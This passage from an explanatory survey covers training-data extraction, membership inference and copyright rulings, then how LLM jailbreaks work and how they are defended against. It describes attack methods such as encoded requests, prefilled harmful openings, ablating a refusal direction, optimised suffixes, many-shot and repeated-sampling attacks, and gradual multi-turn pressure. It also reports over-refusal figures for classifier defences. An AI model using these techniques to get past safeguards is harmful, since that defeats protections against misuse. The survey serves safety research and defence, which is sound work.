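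The standard of evidence has become a practical issue because litigants want to use these studies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models, once fine-tuned, could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, when the customary minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could use the names and the order of events to reconstruct many short phrases it had not memorised.

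According to Cooper, the researchers never ran their procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many of the matches were false. Cooper has co-written studies that use competing measures and so has an interest in the dispute, but the objection about the missing control is sound. Cooper still accepts the paper's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction and thinks fine-tuning could well expose a lot of memorised text.

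### Was a text in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model never outputs it. A simple method is to check whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. An author might use this to find out whether a company trained on her novel. It can also invade privacy. If a clinic trained a model only on its own patients' records, knowing that someone's record was included reveals that the person was a patient.

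Researchers disagree about how well this works on large language models. A model may assign a text high probability because it was trained on that text or because the text is ordinary. Testers often compare older texts that were in the training data with newer ones that were not, but a method that separates the two groups may only be detecting differences in topic or style. For the same reason, the test by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues needs well-matched comparison passages.

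Researchers also disagree about whether extracting a text from a model shows that the text was in its training data. Some consider extraction unreliable evidence because models can also reproduce text that doesn't appear verbatim in their training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-copy in the training data should count as the same text, and that a matched comparison shows how much a model can reproduce without having been trained on it. Their argument is convincing for long, distinctive passages, but a test may show only that the training data included the passage, perhaps as a quotation on another website, rather than the whole book. Failure to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent, since models don't memorise most of their training data.

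### What each defence leaves exposed

Developers can remove repeated passages from the data before training, a step called deduplication. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the same web text with and without it. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, perhaps because the software missed copies that differed slightly. A popular book is especially hard to deduplicate because excerpts and quotations from it appear on so many pages. Deduplication also doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

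An output filter can block a reply that closely matches protected text, but the text stays in the model's weights. Ahmed and colleagues found that Google's service sometimes stopped returning text and linked to a page about its protections against reciting copyrighted material, but they found a way around this. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of each book, but it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. A filter also needs a list of text to block. A company can list bestsellers, but it can't easily list every private fact in its training data.

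Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Suppose two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, differ by a single record. In its basic form, a differentially private training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible trained models. A small $\varepsilon$ gives strong protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. Developers usually achieve this by limiting the effect of each training example and adding random noise to the weight adjustments.

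The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in many records. If 500 records contain the same phone number, removing all of them can change the probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{500 \times 0.1} = e^{50}$, so the guarantee offers no practical protection. Carlini and colleagues also noted in 2022 that private training was slow and expensive and generally produced worse models.

### Consequences for privacy and copyright

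Most private individuals can take some reassurance from Carlini and colleagues' finding that models rarely memorised text that appeared only once in the training data. An attacker may also need to know the words that came before the text to extract it. But the largest GPT-Neo model they tested had 6 billion parameters, and they expected much larger models to memorise text with just a handful of copies. Someone whose address appears on many websites is at greater risk, and deleting those pages later doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

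One disputed question in copyright law is whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled that it can. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court treated both the lyrics memorised in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies as unauthorised reproductions. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the replies. It also rejected OpenAI's defence that an exception for text and data mining applied, because the exception covers temporary analysis and not lasting copies inside a model.

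According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simply asking for a song's words was enough to get the lyrics without a jailbreak, and the court could recognise the originals despite errors in some replies. OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (April 2026) reported that the company considers the ruling a misunderstanding of the technology, since models learn statistical relationships and do not store retrievable copies of their training data. That is hard to reconcile with a model that can regenerate a novel from its opening words, though it may fairly describe how a model handles most of its training text. Whether weights with that ability legally count as a copy is a separate question.

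The same court has since ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that Suno must pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the judges again found that memorisation in the model infringed copyright. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some information but still contains a recognisable work. On this point, their decision contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

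Ahmed and colleagues counted two cases decided in the United States by January 2026. Both courts found that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits, and both noted that the authors who sued had not presented compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. The 2025 study of open-weight models gives authors better evidence, but only for some books. If a court decided that Llama 3.1 70B contained a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download of the model might count as distributing the book. But authors may struggle to sue as a group, because the same model has memorised some of their books and almost nothing of others.

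Cooper and colleagues add that the effort needed to extract a text may affect who is liable. A developer has a weaker defence if an ordinary question produces a protected text than if a user had to send thousands of prompts. A red team that extracts a passage should therefore record the prompts it used and how many attempts it made, including failed ones.

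## Jailbreaks: why trained refusals can be bypassed

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training or other safeguards should have prevented. Because safety training doesn't reliably erase what a model learned in pre-training, an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

### What safety training leaves in place

A model can earn the reward for refusing by becoming more likely to refuse requests that look harmful, without losing the relevant knowledge. Losing that knowledge would also reduce its reward in the rest of fine-tuning, which rewards correct answers to exam questions that require the same chemistry a poisoner could use.

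Developers also limit how far reinforcement learning can change a model. A common form of this training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is a copy from before this stage. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. For the choice of a single token it is

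$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_v \pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_0(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and $\beta$ sets the price of disagreement. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, but it also favours ways of refusing that leave most of the original model intact.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

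*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this kind of training. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two. In a mild example, GPT-4 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the prompt also told it to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing to help. The model follows the added instruction because it is harmless, and text that begins with an enthusiastic yes rarely continues with a refusal.

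The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Pre-training includes almost every kind of text on the web, but the harmful requests in safety training are mostly ordinary sentences. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when it was written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The model had learned to read Base64 in pre-training, but its safety training probably included no examples of refusing a request written that way.

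Wei and colleagues tested the first explanation by changing the attacks slightly, using 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had treated as harmful. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer by agreeing worked on about seven of them, but telling it to begin with a simple greeting worked on only two. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight, and reversing those instructions worked on none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the content of the added instructions mattered, not just their presence.

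Combinations of methods were much more effective. The best one worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of the 28 methods the team counted succeeded on each model. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and all the role-play attacks failed on it, but other methods still worked.

Those models are now obsolete, but the paper's findings about scale still matter. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly immune to the Base64 attack because it couldn't read Base64. GPT-4 could, and attackers were able to exploit that new ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *Generalization Limits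 of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds some support for mismatched generalisation. It combines techniques that a model can resist individually, which takes the request further from anything in the model's safety training.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) examines where in a reply safety training has its effect. It compares the base and safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using prewritten harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two versions of each model was large for the first few tokens of those answers and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

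To see why this matters, split a harmful answer $h$ into its first token $h_1$ and the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{\text{rest}} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The model will give the harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts, which looks safe in a test. But an attacker who can get the first token in place will get the rest 90% of the time.

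Two experiments are consistent with this explanation. In the first, the team gave the base models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. With the most effective opening, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already complete a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. This change also incurs only a small KL penalty. Raising the probability of a refusal's first token from 1% to 99% adds about 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and the tokens after it add little because the original model would have continued in the same way.

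In the second experiment, the team supplied the start of a harmful answer to the safety-trained Llama. The model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and some commercial services have also let users write the start of a reply.

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training examples. People who write sample answers for training don't begin a harmful reply and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

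Both models were small, and refusals in newer ones may depend less on the first few words. Models can also still register harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn partway through models' harmful answers. The models' internal activity at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and more clearly as the answer got longer, but this information was not stopping the answer.

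### A direction for refusal

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called an activation. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept such as "this text is in French" may correspond to a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) searched for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

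They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This produced a candidate for each layer and for several token positions, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate test instructions. To erase it, they removed the part of every activation $x$ that lies along it:

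$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If activations had only two numbers and $\hat{r}$ were $(1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 2)$ would become $(0, 2)$. Everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was.

With the direction erased, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests. When the team added the direction instead, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed after the erasure, which is good evidence that the ability to refuse is largely separate from the abilities it guards. (Anyone who has a model's weights can make the erasure permanent.)

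The direction did not account for all refusals. With its direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of another set of requests, but to only 22.6% when its standard safety instructions were in the context. Arditi and colleagues also warn that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal, and that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) has since applied the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are newer but also small.

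In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of questions too vague to answer. Many of the directions differed substantially. Adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the other categories. So a single direction can control refusal even though several mechanisms contribute to it.

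Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate processes in a model. According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If this holds widely, some jailbreaks work even though the model recognises the request as harmful.

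### Optimised suffixes

Some attacks use a program to find text that nobody would think of writing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a method that adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. The program uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements in the string would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. The final string usually looks like gibberish. As Qi and colleagues point out, the method targets only the first few words of the reply because a reply that begins by agreeing tends to continue that way.

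A single suffix optimised on 25 requests at once also worked on other requests. Suffixes built against Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and many worked on unrelated models that split text into different tokens. An attacker could therefore prepare a suffix on a downloaded model and try it on a commercial one.

Arditi and colleagues studied how one such suffix affected Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests strongly activated the refusal direction, even when followed by a random suffix, but the optimised suffix reduced this activation almost to the level of harmless requests. The parts of the network that contributed most to refusal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The evidence for this explanation comes from only one suffix and one very small model.

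Attacks transfer between models less reliably than the early results suggested. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also ran its own tests, tried prompts built against four models on three others. An updated attack that combines an optimised suffix with a written prompt succeeded about 43% of the time, less than half its rate on the original models. Some other attacks did better on the new models than on the original ones, probably because a prompt written to get past a strong model easily gets past a weak one.

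### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long prompt filled with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends with the attacker's real request. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues) describes it as an extension of few-shot prompting, in which a user shows a model a few examples of a task. Models are good at continuing patterns, and the invented exchanges set a pattern of compliance. The attack became practical when context windows grew long enough to hold hundreds of examples.

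In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. If $p$ is the probability of the harmful reply and $n$ is the number of examples, a power law has the form

$$-\log p = C n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the model and the task. Take $C = 12$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ as an illustration. With 16 examples the right side is 3, so $p$ is about 5%. With 64 examples it is 1.5 and $p$ is 22%, and with 256 it is 0.75 and $p$ is 47%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the quantity on the left. Progress slows but doesn't stop, and a test with a handful of examples would make the model look much safer than it is.

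### Many attempts with random changes

An attacker can also send the same request again and again with small random changes, such as altered characters or word order, until one version works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack success rate (ASR) after $N$ attempts roughly follows

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

The formula has the same form as the one for many-shot jailbreaking, but here $N$ is the number of separate attempts, and a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. With $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. A tester can fit the curve and use it to predict the success rate at ten times as many attempts.

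This growth is slower than we'd get if every request were equally hard. If each attempt at any request had a 5% chance, 100 attempts would break more than 99% of them. In practice some requests fall quickly and others hardly ever do. Suppose the chance of success per attempt, $q$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The average share that remains unbroken after $N$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^N \, dq = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

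Each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially, yet the average falls only as a power of $N$, because the hardest requests make up more and more of what remains. (When few requests remain, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ is close to the share unbroken, so this matches the formula above with $b = 1$.)

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured curves are clean power laws. Other researchers had noticed success rising faster than the formula predicts at large $N$, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once only a few requests are left unbroken, the overall failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for each of those requests individually. It is therefore risky to forecast far beyond the number of attempts made.

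The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that if neither the prompts nor the model's replies vary, a hundred attempts amount to one attempt repeated. It recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by $N$. This ratio was at least 0.97 in its main experiments.

### Gradual pressure and automated attackers

Multi-turn attacks spread a request over a conversation. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft researchers published in 2024. It starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards restricted content. Microsoft said the technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. No single message needs to look harmful, and the model's earlier answers become part of the context it continues.

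Giarrusso and colleagues argue that this makes the attack hard to detect, because a system scanning for harmful content may find none until the end. They asked 48 students to attack a small Italian model and collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial messages in each. Xu and colleagues suggest that models resist this attack poorly because safety training consists mainly of short, single-turn exchanges. If they are right, this is another case of mismatched generalisation.

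Attackers can also use a second model to write a prompt, read the target's refusal, revise the prompt and try again. Early jailbreaks depended on human ingenuity, but an automated attacker can produce hundreds of varied prompts overnight, and it improves as language models do. Wei and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to identify the words in a request that an attacker should disguise.

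### Which attacks still work

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models. The table gives success rates for five of the attacks on four of the newer models. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the 13.

| How the attack works | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix with a written prompt | 0% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Repeated random changes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4% | 10% |
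| Second model revises failed prompts | 16.5% | 14% | 54.5% | 80% |
| Gradual pressure over several turns | 53% | 35.5% | 25% | 64.5% |
| Request disguised as an ordinary task | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27% | 81% |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 16.8% | 23.2% | 23.6% | 61.8% |

Optimised suffixes were once one of the strongest attacks, succeeding on 95% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but are now one of the weakest, at least on the three proprietary models. Attacks that read like normal conversation or work have remained much more effective, probably because a model that refused everything resembling them would be useless. Newer models are not always safer. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, did slightly worse on average than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

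The low figures for random changes call for some caution because this attack depends on the number of attempts. Against Llama 3 8B, Xu and colleagues used an average of about 29,000 tokens on each request, and an attacker who made more attempts might do better. *Depth, Not Breadth* also combines repeated attempts with rewriting the request as computer code, and argues that varying characters alone had missed much of what repetition can do.

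The newest models in the survey date from 2025, so its percentages don't describe the leading models of late 2026. Jailbreaks remain a problem, though. In November 2026, Kumari reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published a framework for ranking successful jailbreaks by severity. Companies would have little use for such a framework if they expected to eliminate jailbreaks soon.

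### How far better training can help

The most direct response to shallow refusals is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B on 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
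| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was largest for the attack that most resembles the new training examples, and the optimised suffix still worked on almost a fifth of the requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) deepens refusals by arranging safety training in stages. Across three models, this method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. It also made attacks that supply the start of an answer less effective.

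Adversarial training means generating attacks during training and teaching the model to refuse them. It works well against known attacks, but it can leave a model vulnerable to other attacks and make it refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted every role-play attack but remained vulnerable to other kinds, and it refused a harmless request when someone put it in a role-play prompt. A developer who trains against each new jailbreak may end up with a model that refuses legitimate requests from novelists but still helps a determined attacker.

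Another approach, called circuit breakers, trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts producing harmful content, whatever the prompt. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate each attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a Llama model, circuit breakers cut the success of persuasive prompts by 96%, but they cut the success of gradual multi-turn pressure by only 24%. On a Mistral model, they cut the success of multi-turn pressure by 63%.

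In deliberative alignment, developers teach a model the text of a safety policy and train it to reason about how the policy applies before it answers. In principle, this addresses both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues identified. A model that works out the meaning of an encoded or disguised request can apply the policy to that meaning, and developers can state in the policy which objective takes priority. OpenAI used the method for o1-mini, which had the lowest average in the survey, and Xu and colleagues think the method contributed to that result.

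Xu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their data can't settle it. OpenAI also filtered o1-mini's training data and added guardrails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came fairly close to o1-mini's results, though the survey doesn't list deliberative alignment among the methods used for either. Xu and colleagues also checked whether the newer models had seen the test requests in training, and concluded that this couldn't explain all of the improvement. Gradual pressure still worked on o1-mini for 53% of requests, and disguised tasks worked for 68.5%. Reasoning helps only if the model recognises what the conversation is leading to, and these attacks are designed to hide that.

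## Filters around the model and the effort needed to defeat them

A developer who can't train a model to refuse every harmful request can add other models as filters. An input classifier checks whether the user's message is harmful, an output classifier checks the reply, and either can stop the exchange.

Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between helping and refusing, but a classifier has no such conflict because it only labels text as harmful or harmless. An output classifier can also catch a harmful answer however the user obtained it. An attacker must get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers with the same prompt.

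Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each layer helped a version of Anthropic's Claude, using prompts from a red-teaming exercise. About 16% of the prompts worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. (The first figure is low probably because many testers had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them.)

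### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The permitted list helps prevent over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because without it a classifier might learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

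A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak methods, while another model generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the resulting data, mixed with ordinary harmless text. A developer can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

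Users see a chatbot's reply as it is generated, so an output classifier has to check the reply before it is finished. After each token, Anthropic's classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

### What the first human red team found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. To qualify, the method had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

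None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, none answered more than five. One attack initially appeared to answer all ten because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing answers long enough to cover many points on the marking scheme.

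However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which no company could accept in a product. The test didn't measure such refusals, so a filter that refused everything would also have passed. The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000-hour result comes from the prototype and the 0.38% figure from the later version, though the two are sometimes quoted together. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

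### A cheaper successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless material or had the model answer in code words. A reply that uses innocent names for dangerous chemicals looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the reply. Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

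Anthropic's first fix was an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the request. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. The company then put a small classifier in front of it, so the larger one examined only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's own activations. A jailbroken model may still register that a request is harmful, and a probe can make use of that information. It calculates

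$$z = w \cdot a + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $a$ contains the activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. The model has already computed $a$, so the probe costs almost nothing.

Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. The team therefore averaged $z$ over 16 tokens and gave each position $t$ a weight in the loss proportional to $e^{z_t}$, where $z_t$ is the average at that position. A position that scores 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −2. Rating the opening as harmless adds little to the loss, but a confident false alarm adds a lot.

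If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1, the combined score is 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 66%. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

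The table compares the four designs. A flaw counts as serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws | Running cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
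| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly cheaper to run, with an overhead that Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, compared with four for the older pair. But at the older pair's rate of serious flaws, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the design just before it, that chance would have been nearly even. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that expert testers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for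 that earlier design, although the bounty hunters had found none. In February 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had succeeded against classifiers of this kind.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If ten of the million were real attacks and the system caught them all, the other 490 refusals would affect people who had done nothing wrong. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, so students and working chemists are wrongly refused more often than the average suggests. A test of safeguards should therefore also report over-refusal. Scale Labs does this in its FORTRESS benchmark, which gives each model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests.

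### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses another measure, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute found one for every system it tested. This took ten minutes and a publicly known method for one model, but more than seven hours and a new method for another released six months later. Both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. These times cover only two models, and the test measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct or usable by a novice.

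In later work on cyber misuse, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

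NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes two safeguards around OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a second model that decides whether a reply breaks the rules. Two of the GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that monitor their activations and can pause a reply while another check runs. In the models' system card, which describes their testing, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

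Even so, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to an account of the system card by Penligent, another security vendor. The jailbreaks worked throughout long hacking tasks and didn't appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks it was told about, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

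### What an attack costs

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures robustness in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues wrote software to combine 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one area.

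| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok's weakest area, cyber, at $24. It also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every area, but the technical report doesn't support this. The report gives $58 as the cost of an attack that works in at least one area, and the expert combinations included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

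The announcement says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 combinations reached 75% in any area. A model could have answered half the requests in an area and still have counted as holding. If one in a thousand combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 37% of the time. The automated graders may also have missed some successes, since they overlooked 23.6% of those that people identified in a validation sample. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which they consider especially effective against the best-defended models.

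GPT-5.5's safeguards also withstood FAR.AI's tests, although the UK institute had broken them in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the systems may have been different. The methods also differed, since FAR.AI's software tried fixed combinations, while an expert can learn from each refusal. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,800, far less than $14,000. FAR.AI's costs also assume that the attacker already has its software. They are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure what a real attacker would pay.

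### Why protection is uneven

The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attack. It compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help an attacker who writes in a language or code that the main model understands but a smaller monitoring model doesn't.

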